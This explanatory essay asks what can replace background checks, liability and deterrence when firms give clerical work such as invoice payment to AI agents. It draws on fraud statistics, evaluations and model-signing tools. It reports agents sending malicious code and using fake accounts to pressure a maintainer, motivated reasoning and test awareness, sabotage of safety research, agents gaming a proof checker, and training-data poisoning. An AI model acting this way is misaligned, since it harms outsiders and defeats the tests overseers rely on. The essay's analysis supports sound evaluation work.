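# What Replaces Background Checks and Contractual Liability When Work Is Delegated to AI Agents

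## How organisations come to trust human staff

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal, chooses its own steps and acts through tools such as email, code or payment systems. Companies now give these agents work that employees used to do. An organisation that gives the same work to a person relies on long-established arrangements. It checks the applicant's past, binds the new hire by contract, answers to outsiders for what the employee does, insures against theft, and can dismiss, sue or report an employee who cheats. None of these arrangements was designed for software. Working out which of them have an equivalent for AI agents requires knowing what they do for employers of people and how well they work.

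One agent may involve several companies. The model is the trained system that selects the agent's actions, and one model can run in many agents at once. The developer is the company that trains the model. The vendor sells the agent or access to the model, and may also be the developer. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work, in a role like that of an employer with staff.

A hypothetical firm pays 50,000 supplier invoices a year, averaging 4,000 dollars each. That is about 200 payments every working day and 200 million dollars a year. Until now, an accounts-payable clerk has matched each invoice to an order, checked the supplier's bank details and released the money. The firm wants to give this job to an AI agent.

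Clerks in real firms face the same temptations as the clerk in the illustrative firm. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases of people who cheated the organisations they worked for, from 143 countries and territories. Accounting staff committed 13% of these frauds, with a median loss of 164,000 dollars. Of the accounting cases, 30% involved billing schemes, in which the employee gets the employer to pay a false or inflated invoice. The median loss would equal 41 average invoices out of the illustrative firm's 50,000.

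Before the firm gives anyone access to that ledger, it needs four things in place. The first is selection, which means keeping out applicants who are unfit or untrustworthy, and vetting is the set of checks used to do this. The second is attribution, the ability to establish who made a payment that went wrong and on whose behalf. The third is recourse, a way for whoever suffers the loss to recover it from someone able to pay. The fourth is deterrence, the expectation of a penalty that discourages the clerk from stealing in the first place.

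### Checks before hiring

Vetting begins with identity because every later check relies on the person's name. The employer inspects a passport or similar document, then puts the same name on the contract, the payroll and the login that an accounts clerk, for example, uses to release payments. The identity check therefore matters as much for tracing later actions to a person as for deciding whom to hire. Without it, the firm could not tell two years later whose login had approved a payment to a fictitious supplier.

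The employer can then check a candidate's past by searching criminal records, confirming a licence or degree, and calling former employers and referees. Employers make these checks inconsistently. Among the fraudsters in ACFE's cases, employers had checked the employment history of 52%, the criminal record of 50%, and the references of only 32%.

American law gives employers a reason to check the people they hire. Under the tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) of negligent hiring, an employer who carelessly hires an unfit person can owe damages to anyone that person harms. New Jersey Courts' *Negligent Hiring* (2007), a model jury instruction, requires that the employer knew or had reason to know of the employee's particular unfitness, that it could have foreseen the risk to others from hiring such a person, and that the careless hiring was a substantial factor in the harm. Jurors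 consider the nature of the job, whether the employer checked references, the amount of supervision and the records available to the employer at reasonable cost. They must judge by "foresight, not hindsight". In one of the instruction's examples, a taxi firm sees an applicant's licence but never asks whether the authorities have revoked it. The firm may be liable because a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the revocation.

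Under the reasoning of the Colorado Supreme Court in *Raleigh v. Performance Plumbing* (2006), an employer has to check an applicant's background only as far as the job requires. A plumbing company hired an apprentice who wrote on his application that he had a valid driving licence and no moving violations, when his licence was actually suspended. The company did not check because it was not giving him a company vehicle. Seventeen months later, driving home from work in his own truck, he hit two stopped cars and severely injured a mother and son who were standing between them. A jury awarded the family about 3 million dollars, with interest, for negligent hiring, but the award was overturned on appeal. The court held that the job did not include the drive home, so the company's duty of care in hiring him did not extend to the people he encountered on it. In an earlier case, a truck driver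 who had concealed a record of violence sexually assaulted a woman on a cross-country trip. The same court held that his employer had a duty to choose a safe driver, but not to search for that record.

All this helps the illustrative firm less than it might seem, because negligent hiring law protects outsiders. A dishonest accounts-payable clerk is most likely to harm the firm itself. The tort gives the firm a reason to check the clerk's background before hiring, but doesn't compensate it for its own losses.

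### What the checks catch

Employers had run background checks on 64% of the fraudsters in ACFE's cases before hiring them, and 88% of those checks found no red flags. In the other 12%, the employer hired the person despite a red flag. Only 4% of all the fraudsters had a prior fraud conviction, and another 6% had been charged but not convicted. Even if employers had found every prior fraud conviction and rejected those applicants, they would have prevented at most one in 25 of these frauds.

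These numbers don't measure how well vetting works, because ACFE studies only frauds that happened and were investigated. Applicants whom a check kept out never appear in the data. The 4% also doesn't show whether a conviction is a bad sign, which depends on how common convictions are among honest workers. If one honest worker in a hundred had a fraud conviction, a fraudster would be four times as likely to have one, and the check would be informative even though it missed 96% of the cases. To learn whether a record predicts conduct, researchers would have to follow people with and without records into the same jobs.

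Minor, Persico and Weiss, in *Criminal background and job performance* (2018), did so with 10,699 workers whom American employers had taken on in sales and customer service, mostly at call centres. Employers dismissed 4.5% of them for misconduct, a term that can cover anything from theft to absenteeism and bad language. In sales, workers with a criminal record were about 34% likelier to go this way than workers without one. In customer service the link was weaker, and statistically borderline. A third more sounds like a lot, but misconduct dismissals in sales ran at 5.9%, so the gap comes to roughly two extra dismissals per hundred workers. Against that, workers with a record stayed in the job about 19 days longer on average and were less likely to quit. (Employers had already turned away some applicants with records, presumably the less promising ones, so the figures describe only those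 who got through.)

Minor and colleagues also found no less misconduct among employers who had the criminal-record information than among employers who did not. This provides little evidence against background checks in sales, where a record mattered most, because adding the employers without the information brought only 15 more workers into the sales sample. Those employers could also look for other traits that go with a clean record, and they tended to hire people with more schooling and fewer short jobs.

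Call-centre evidence is a limited guide to how a clerk who releases 200 payments a day will behave, though the sales result is a warning. Asked about jobs that involve sensitive business information, Minor advised caution in Kellogg Insight's *Should You Hire Someone with a Criminal Record?*: "I would think twice before hiring someone with a record in that setting." In a BioMed Central blog post, also titled *Criminal background and job performance*, however, the researchers write that employers mainly fear large negligent-hiring judgments for violent acts. They add that no systematic evidence supports this fear, and that the usual losses are probably from absenteeism and petty theft.

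Closer screening may make a criminal record much less useful for predicting how someone will perform. In *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, Lundquist, Pager and Strader followed about 1.3 million people who joined the US armed forces between 2002 and 2009. Recruiters had admitted 4,862 of them despite a felony-level offence, after considering their age at the time, the circumstances, references and a personal interview. After controlling for factors such as education and branch of service, the study found that these recruits were no more likely than others to leave early for misconduct or poor performance, and were promoted faster. The military watches its people around the clock, so the result may not apply to ordinary office work. Still, it is consistent with the call-centre study in suggesting that a record alone carries some information in some jobs, but can add little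 once someone has carefully assessed the individual.

### Contract, employer's liability and the bond

Once the clerk starts work, the firm relies on the duties the clerk owes it rather than on vetting. In law an employee is an agent, and the employer is the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. Cheong, Hua and colleagues set out an agent's duties in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, using the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American case law. The agent must act solely for the principal, take no secret profit, keep confidences, report material facts, work with care and obey lawful instructions. These duties cover misconduct that the written contract doesn't mention, which matters because nobody could list every way to misuse a payment system. A clerk who approves a cousin's padded invoice for a share of the proceeds has broken several of them, whatever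 the contract says, and must compensate the firm for its loss and may have to hand over the profit.

In ACFE's study, 56% of victims recovered nothing, 29% recovered part of the loss and 15% recovered all of it. Victims sued in only 25% of cases. Of those suits, 82% ended in a settlement or a judgment for the victim, though employers presumably sue where they expect to find money.

Outsiders are better placed. Vicarious liability, also called respondeat superior, makes an employer answer for wrongs that staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer chose and supervised them with care. If the clerk negligently causes a supplier a loss for which the law allows a claim, the supplier can pursue the firm and need not depend on the clerk's savings. The limit is the scope of the job. In the plumbing case the jury found that the apprentice's drive home fell outside it, and since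 the negligent-hiring claim failed as well, the family had nothing left against the company. The two rules have different gaps. Vicarious liability requires no fault in the employer but stops at the edge of the job. Negligent hiring can reach past that edge but requires a careless choice. (Cheong and colleagues argue that vicarious liability does not fit AI agents, a dispute that turns on points of law peculiar to software.)

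Employers can insure against their own losses from employee theft by buying a fidelity bond. The insurer covers the loss up to a stated sum, even if the employee has already spent the money. But according to Minor and colleagues, a worker's criminal record rules out private insurance against that worker's misconduct. The US government's Federal Bonding Program partly fills this gap by giving some employers limited cover during an eligible worker's first six months.

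Employers will accept such cover in place of some vetting. In *Increasing the Demand for Workers with a Criminal Record*, Cullen, Dobbie and Hoffman (2023) describe a staffing platform that put hypothetical choices to hiring managers, whose answers affected which workers could later take jobs with their businesses. Initially, 39% of businesses were willing to work with people who had a criminal record. The share rose to over 50% when crime and safety insurance was offered. A single performance review had a similar effect, as did a background check limited to the past year. The platform then relaxed its background-check requirement and offered the insurance to interested businesses. The four jobs can, to some degree, substitute for one another, because an employer who is sure of getting the money back needs to know less about the person.

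### Dismissal, prosecution and reputation

Deterrence, by contrast, has to work before anything goes wrong. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) describes how people who hold authority act knowing that what they do now may affect what others permit them to do later. A scientist tempted to loosen a numerical check so that a failed simulation looks successful knows that they may personally face consequences. A clerk could lose their job, their reference and the chance of other work in finance, and perhaps go to prison. DeBardeleben grants that this pressure is often weak and not always fair.

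The punishments ACFE found for workplace fraud can reasonably be called weak. Employers dismissed 68% of the fraudsters and imposed no punishment at all on 4%. They referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in 2008, and 72% of the referrals led to a conviction, mostly through a plea, so about two in five of the frauds ended in a conviction. Owners and executives lost their posts in only 52% of cases, although their median fraud cost 475,000 dollars, against 50,000 for ordinary employees. These figures cover only the frauds that were discovered, typically after 12 months. The number that are never discovered is unknown, but an employee considering fraud would also take into account the chance of not being caught.

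Many employers do not refer fraud to the police. Of those who made no referral, 51% thought internal discipline was enough and 35% feared bad publicity. In Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening as Fraud Prevention* (2026), ACFE's research director, Mason Wilder, points out that unreported fraudsters go on to new jobs with no paper trail for a background check to find, which "just makes them some other organization's problem." This must account for some of the clean checks, and perhaps for some of the 85% of fraudsters with no known history of discipline for fraud. Employers also overlook their own records. Of the fraudsters who did have such a history, nearly two-thirds had already been disciplined by the organisation they defrauded, some of them by an earlier employer too.

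Colleagues make up for some of this. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. 84% of the fraudsters also showed at least one behavioural warning sign, most often living beyond their means. However, investigators recorded those signs after identifying the culprit, and nobody counted how many honest colleagues showed the same signs.

### One person or several parties

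Despite these failings, the human arrangements all apply to the same person. The clerk has a name that ties a payment to a human being, a past that an employer can search, limited assets that a court can reach, and a future that a conviction would damage. One arrangement can therefore strengthen another. A prosecution punishes the theft, may bring an order to repay, and leaves a record for the next employer's check. An employer who hushes up the theft weakens several of these safeguards at once.

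When an AI agent does a clerk's work, the grounds for trust that were combined in one person are split up. Most of what corresponds to the clerk's past lies with the developer, who trained the model and may since have changed it. The login belongs to the deployer, while other firms may be running the same model in their own agents. Any money to cover a loss must come from the deployer, the vendor or the developer, and contracts and courts decide who pays. Nothing corresponds to the clerk's future prospects, since AI agents, as Cheong and colleagues write, have "no assets, no reputation, no freedom at stake". DeBardeleben adds that engineers have real controls, since they can retrain a model, restrict its tools or shut it down, but that the consequences of a bad action fall on the people and organisations around the system, not on the component that chose the action.

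An AI agent is not necessarily a worse choice than an employee. DeBardeleben expects many AI systems to outperform many people on many tasks, and an agent has no personal financial needs or family ties that could create a conflict of interest. But a firm that hires and supervises a person can rely on vetting, liability, reputation and sanctions together, whereas for an agent it has to find a substitute for each.

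A good counterpart for AI agents does the same job as the original measure rather than a similar one, is in use rather than just proposed, and has evidence that it works. The benchmark for whether it works is the human clerk firms actually hire, under the checks they actually run. A test that lets some bad agents through can still be useful, given that 88% of the background checks run on the fraudsters in ACFE's data came back clean. Similarly, a vendor that reliably covered a third of a deployer's losses would leave the deployer better off than the employer in a typical fraud case, who recovers nothing.

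## Evaluations as a substitute for vetting

An AI model has no criminal record and no former employer to call. The closest thing to a check on its character is an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how reliably it does it, or how it tends to behave. Instead of looking into the model's past, testers build an imitation company, put the model to work in it and record what happens. They can give the model the same chance to steal a thousand times, so they can learn things about it that no employer learns about an applicant. But a criminal record shows what a person did when no future employer was watching, and a staged situation can show that about a model only if the model takes it for real.

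### From ability to temptation

Testers normally measure capability first, by giving the model tasks with known right answers and counting how many it completes. In τ-bench, a common test modeled on a customer-service desk, the agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings. An accounts-payable version would give the agent orders, invoices and supplier records, and compare the payments it released with the ones it should have released.

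Scores of this kind can overstate or understate an agent's ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so some passes may reflect a shortcut rather than hacking skill. AISI has also shown that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, so a test with little computing power can understate what the agent will do with more.

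Even an accurate score is only an average. An agent that gets 98% of invoices right may fail on the same 2% every time, such as those in foreign currency, which the firm can give to a person instead. It may also fail on a different 2% each time, so nobody knows which invoices to check. Testers run the same task repeatedly to tell these cases apart.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web research and handling files. Each model attempted each task five times under identical conditions. They then reworded the instructions, renamed data fields and made tools fail at random. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds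 or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that pays an invoice correctly in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

Consistency was low in all 15 models. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years of releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. The newest models broke rules much less often, and their confidence matched their actual success rate more closely. When models did break a rule on τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is the violation that matters most to a firm filling an accounts-payable role.

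The τ-bench results come from only 26 tasks, because an earlier team had found errors in the other 24. An AI model judged violations. Developers have since released stronger models, but newer models had not been much more consistent than older ones, so a firm has little reason to assume that the latest release has solved the problem.

An agent that can do a clerk's job may still misbehave, and testers check for this separately. AISI distinguishes tests of what a model can do from alignment evaluations, which test whether it will misbehave when given the opportunity, "a significantly harder scientific problem". Testers write a scenario in which the easiest way to reach the goal breaks a rule. For example, a supplier might threaten to stop deliveries unless it is paid today, when the agent has not yet confirmed the supplier's new bank details. Testers let the agent run, read the record of what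 it did, then change one detail at a time to find out what causes the behaviour.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran simulations of this sort in summer 2026 on models from six companies, including its own. It cites as a reason for concern a real case in which a volunteer who maintains open-source software rejected an AI agent's contribution, and the agent published a personal attack to make the volunteer change the decision.

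When a developer releases a model, it publishes the results in a system card. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model as apparently its best-aligned release so far, meaning the one that most reliably acts as intended. It also wrote that the model sometimes takes "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success", and disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, the failure rate on a test for destructive actions in a live computer system fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These rates are useful for comparing versions, but multiplying 0.8% by 50,000 invoices would not predict the number of failures, because testers choose such scenarios to provoke failures and ordinary invoices mostly don't provoke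 them.

### Who runs the tests and what a deployer can see

The developer tests a model earlier and more extensively than anyone else. It can examine unfinished versions and read everything the model writes while reasoning, but it also earns money when the model sells. It is like a recruitment agency that writes a candidate's reference and collects the fee for placing them, although a developer may disclose what few agencies would, such as that a previous model failed a quarter of the time.

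Government institutes provide a partial check. AISI works with developers who volunteer, and sometimes receives a model before release. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes some of AISI's methods for testing whether models reliably follow their intended goals. In one round of tests, AISI examined whether Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage research on AI safety. Neither started sabotage spontaneously, but Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Opus 4.6. AISI warned against concluding too much from the lack of spontaneous sabotage, since it had tried a limited number of scenarios and could not rule out that the models behaved well because they knew they were being tested.

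Outside evaluators can investigate in more depth if the developer gives them access. During some of Anthropic's own security tests, testers told Claude it was in an offline simulation, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate. METR gets transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it.

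The firm deploying an agent has the least information about it. The firm can read the system card and whatever an institute or evaluator publishes, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or the model's full reasoning. Developers also test a model, whereas the firm will use an agent, which is the model plus the firm's instructions, software and payment tools. Rabanser and colleagues tested each model with only one set of surrounding software per benchmark, and note that another set could produce a qualitatively different reliability profile. The firm therefore has to run its own tests, and it can use its own invoices, which no developer has.

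An organisation that uses an AI agent must also set its own pass mark. The law expects a human agent to show the care normal in the trade, but Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no such professional baseline. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves the trial stage, with higher requirements where no person reviews the output. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a human worker.

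### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the illustrative firm tries its agent on 1,000 invoices and the agent pays every one correctly. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of n correct payments in a row is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n correct payments, the firm can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is no higher than about 3/n. For 1,000 trials the limit is about 0.3%, which on 50,000 invoices a year means up to 150 wrong payments, or 600,000 dollars. The true error rate may be much lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to establish that.

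| Clean trials | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong payments a year | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 | 6,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 | 60,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 3 | 12,000 |

The firm would need about 3,700 clean trials to push the limit below 164,000 dollars, the median loss when accounting staff commit fraud. The comparison is rough, since most clerks never steal and a wrong payment is often recoverable. One error among the 1,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.47%, or nearly 950,000 dollars a year.

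An agent with a high success rate on individual tasks may also be unlikely to get through a day without a mistake. If it gets each task right 99% of the time and its errors fall at random, it has about a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a mistake. The clerk's job involves 200 payments a day, which lowers the chance to 13%. The agent would have to get about 99.95% of payments right to have nine error-free days in ten.

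Employers don't hold human applicants to this standard. An employer who watched a candidate process 20 sample invoices perfectly could only rule out error rates above about 14%, and most employers watch fewer than that. Testing an agent produces a much larger quantity of evidence than interviewing a clerk.

However, the calculation holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the real work. A thousand rewordings of one invoice are closer to one trial than to a thousand. In the τ-bench study, each model ran 26 tasks five times each, for a total of 130 runs. Even a model with no violations in those runs could have a violation rate of 2.3%, and repeating tasks provides less evidence than running 130 separate ones would.

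The firm could do better by replaying last year's 50,000 invoices with the payment tool disconnected. If the agent handled all of them correctly, at most about three honest mistakes a year would remain plausible. But the frauds in ACFE's data typically went unnoticed for 12 months, so last year's records may count some fraudulent payments as correct. The records also can't include tricks that fraudsters invent next year after studying how the agent works. Replaying a large archive therefore gives strong evidence about ordinary errors but not about deliberate deception, whether by a supplier or by the agent.

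### When a test became real

Researchers studied whether criminal records predict conduct by tracking workers with and without records in the same jobs. An equivalent study for AI would track models with good and bad test results in real workplaces and measure the losses they cause. The closest thing to such a study so far is an accident in which a test of AI agents affected the real world.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability. AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive, with some safety filters off and internet access enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task as retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise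 in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), counts 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts at two challenges. None of them succeeded, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 may have mistaken its targets for characters in the exercise, since it referred to them as "personas". If this was an honest mistake, the incident is little evidence of how a clerk would act when it knows that the suppliers are real. AISI examined the causes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and its researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026).

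The researchers replayed the episode from just before the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary. They added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation without internet access or asked it directly about the situation.

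After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it continued the task, it attacked anyway, and with all 16 edits it attacked in every observed run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would normally appear in the model's main instructions rather than in a summary, where it might carry less weight.

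This undermines the innocent explanation, and so does Mythos 5's reasoning. The researchers identified 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. One was to treat signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as proof that the maintainer was an AI. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks causes it, though they lack the training data to confirm this.

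In the replays, six of the seven models attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The size of this gap between what models said and did depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models. Even so, a firm should not vet its agent by interviewing it. An agent may correctly explain why it must not pay an unverified supplier, and then pay one after hours of working through a backlog.

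Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They recorded the main reason each model gave when it stopped before doing so.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
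| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models in the table have perfect scores, for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was wrong or not part of the job, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into difficulties. Only these reasons distinguish a model that rejects an attack from one that is merely prevented from carrying it out, and a deployer may be unable to see them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models stopped only by obstacles might misbehave more often where the obstacles are lower. OpenAI's next two models in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, did attack more.

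These results show that, for several models from two developers, a model's own account of what it would do is poor evidence of how it will act. The results come only from hacking exercises, however, and do not show that Mythos 5 would misdirect a payment.

### Models that recognise a test

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models did so much more often and also behaved better, so the researchers do not feel able to attribute the improvement to the models' alignment.

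When a model recognises a test, the results can be distorted in either direction. It may behave better than it would at work if it suspects that its honesty is being graded, or worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake and there is no one to harm. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% result may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But the attacks went beyond its instructions either way, and Mythos 5 had called its real victims simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real.

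This kind of suspicion rose with each of the three OpenAI models in the study. GPT-5.5 called its tools' results fabricated in fewer than 10% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, both far below GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that it could become more common in later models. Hiding the test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an agent in a sealed test environment and tried to conceal its location. The agent still worked out that it was running at AISI, who one of its operators was, and when the institute had done some of its earlier work.

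Human applicants also behave well when they know someone is judging them, which is why employers don't rely on interviews alone. A fraud conviction, by contrast, shows what a clerk did outside a test. An evaluation only shows how a model behaves during one, so it becomes less reliable as models get better at recognising tests. The firm can still learn a lot from a failed test, but less from a pass. Background checks have a similar limit, since most of the fraudsters who underwent one had passed. The firm can at least make its test hard to recognise by using real invoices, its normal software and an ordinary day's volume of work.

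### Agents that work together

Most tests cover one agent at a time, but a firm may well use several. One might register suppliers, another match invoices to orders, and a third release payments. An agent that behaves well alone may start copying bad behavior from the others.

A Google DeepMind study, described in The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, shows how this can happen without any agent persuading another. The agents were proving mathematical theorems and shared a library of accepted proofs. One agent found a flaw in the automatic checker and used it to get fake proofs into the library, where other agents looking for good technique found them and copied the trick. By tbreak's account, the group had produced 37 genuine proofs before this, then cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes,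 warning others and filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Tips from colleagues expose many workplace frauds, but only because someone with authority acts on them.

It is not yet known how strong the effect is outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews incidents in which agents shared exploits on a message board, and points out that the agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may have swayed them because it helped justify what they were already doing. The theorem-proving agents, by contrast, came across the fake proofs while looking for good technique. A firm that plans to use a team of agents should therefore test the whole team, and include in the test an agent that cuts corners.

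### One result for every copy

An evaluation applies to every copy of the same model with the same instructions and tools, so a firm that needs ten agents at the end of the quarter can test one and start all ten, whereas it would have to vet ten clerks separately. Testers can also run a scenario thousands of times, changing a single word between runs, which they couldn't do with a job applicant. When they find a fault, the developer can try to correct it for all customers at once. These advantages make evaluation a better way to screen agents for honest mistakes on routine invoices than any method employers have for screening people.

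But a fault the testers miss is also in every copy. A forged invoice that fools one of ten human clerks may not fool the next, because they have different weaknesses, but one that fools an agent will probably fool all ten copies of it. It will probably also fool copies at other firms that use the same model and a similar set-up, which matters to anyone insuring them. An attacker who poisons the training data can even plant a fault that ordinary tests never trigger.

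The result also applies only to the version tested. In the 100 simulated exercises, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, and rose from zero to 7% and then 32% across three OpenAI models. A firm that had tested GPT-5.5 and moved to GPT-6 Astra without testing again would have relied on a clean result for a model it no longer used. Clerks can change too, but seldom overnight and in every branch at once. Each time the vendor replaces the model, the firm has to test the new version on its invoices before letting it release a payment.

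## Model provenance as a substitute for a work history

A test result applies to one version of one model, so it is useful to the firm only if that same version is paying the invoices. An employer rarely has this worry about a clerk, because the person it interviewed is the one who starts work. For an agent, the firm needs to know the model's provenance, which is the record of who trained it, what base model and data they used, and what anyone has changed since. Employers use a work history to confirm who an applicant is and to guess how the applicant will behave. Provenance records can confirm a model's identity very well, but they are a poor guide to its behaviour.

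### A signed model on its way to the deployer

Suppose the illustrative firm runs its agent on an open-weight model, one that the developer lets anyone download. The model arrives as a set of large files that mostly contain its weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine the model's answers. Before the files reach the firm's server, they may pass through a public catalogue, a cloud company and a consultant, any of whom could alter them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) notes that the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it.

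Developers can protect the files with a cryptographic signature. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced an open-source tool for this, led by people from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tool computes a hash of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character. It then writes a manifest that lists each file beside its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains.

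Next, the developer signs the manifest. Signing normally requires a secret key that the developer must guard for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to avoid this. A certificate authority confirms the developer's identity and issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log that nobody can edit.

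According to the tool's own description, *model-signing 1.1.1*, when the firm downloads the model, its software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

| Check | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The hashes match the manifest | Nobody has changed the files since the developer signed them | What was in the files at that moment |
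| The signature and certificate are valid | Someone in control of the named identity signed these files | Whether the firm should trust that identity |
| The public log contains the signing | The developer can spot signatures it never authorised | Whether the developer looks |

The log guards against a dishonest insider who releases a model in the company's name, but none of the checks covers what happened before signing. Google (2025) says that signing's guarantees hold only if nobody has compromised the systems on which the developer trained the model. If an intruder tampered with the training, the developer would sign the damaged model in good faith and the model would pass every check.

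If the consultant fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples, such as the firm's old invoices), the hashes no longer match and the developer's signature correctly fails. The consultant can sign the new files, but the firm must then trust the consultant as well as the developer.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. A signature is a stronger check on identity than a passport, because a forger would have to break the cryptography or take over the developer's identity, and a firm using the model can repeat the check daily at almost no cost.

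### The list of ingredients

A signature identifies who signed a model but not what went into it. For that, the developer can supply a bill of materials, a structured list of the base model, datasets and software components. This is the closest thing a model has to a CV, and like a CV, it lists claims without proving them. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, Sharif points out that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's lineage without cryptographic proof. A developer can sign the list, but that shows only who wrote it. An employer can check a CV by calling the previous employer it names, but a deployer usually can't confirm that a developer used exactly the datasets listed.

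The EU's AI Act makes part of this disclosure compulsory by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The stated aim is to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, enforce their rights. A photographer may learn from the summary whether a developer collected pictures from a certain website. But a summary of such an enormous collection of text is far too coarse to show the illustrative firm whether anything in the data would make the model pay a false invoice.

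Even so, these lists are useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find that a dataset is corrupt, every firm with an accurate bill of materials can check whether its agent depends on it. A firm without one has to ask its vendor and wait.

### When the deployer cannot see the model

Many firms never hold the model's files, so they have nothing to hash. Their software sends text to the vendor's computers through an API, a connection between programs, and gets text back. According to Sharif, no system in commercial use signs each answer in a way that ties it to a particular model version. These firms therefore have to rely on the vendor to tell them which model they are using.

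A vendor has a reason to break that promise, since a smaller or older model costs less to run. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), an early study of the problem, calls this model substitution and considers a vendor that swaps models for only a random subset of requests. If the illustrative firm's vendor did this with one request in ten, and each invoice took one request, a model the firm had never tested would handle 5,000 invoices a year, worth 20 million dollars.

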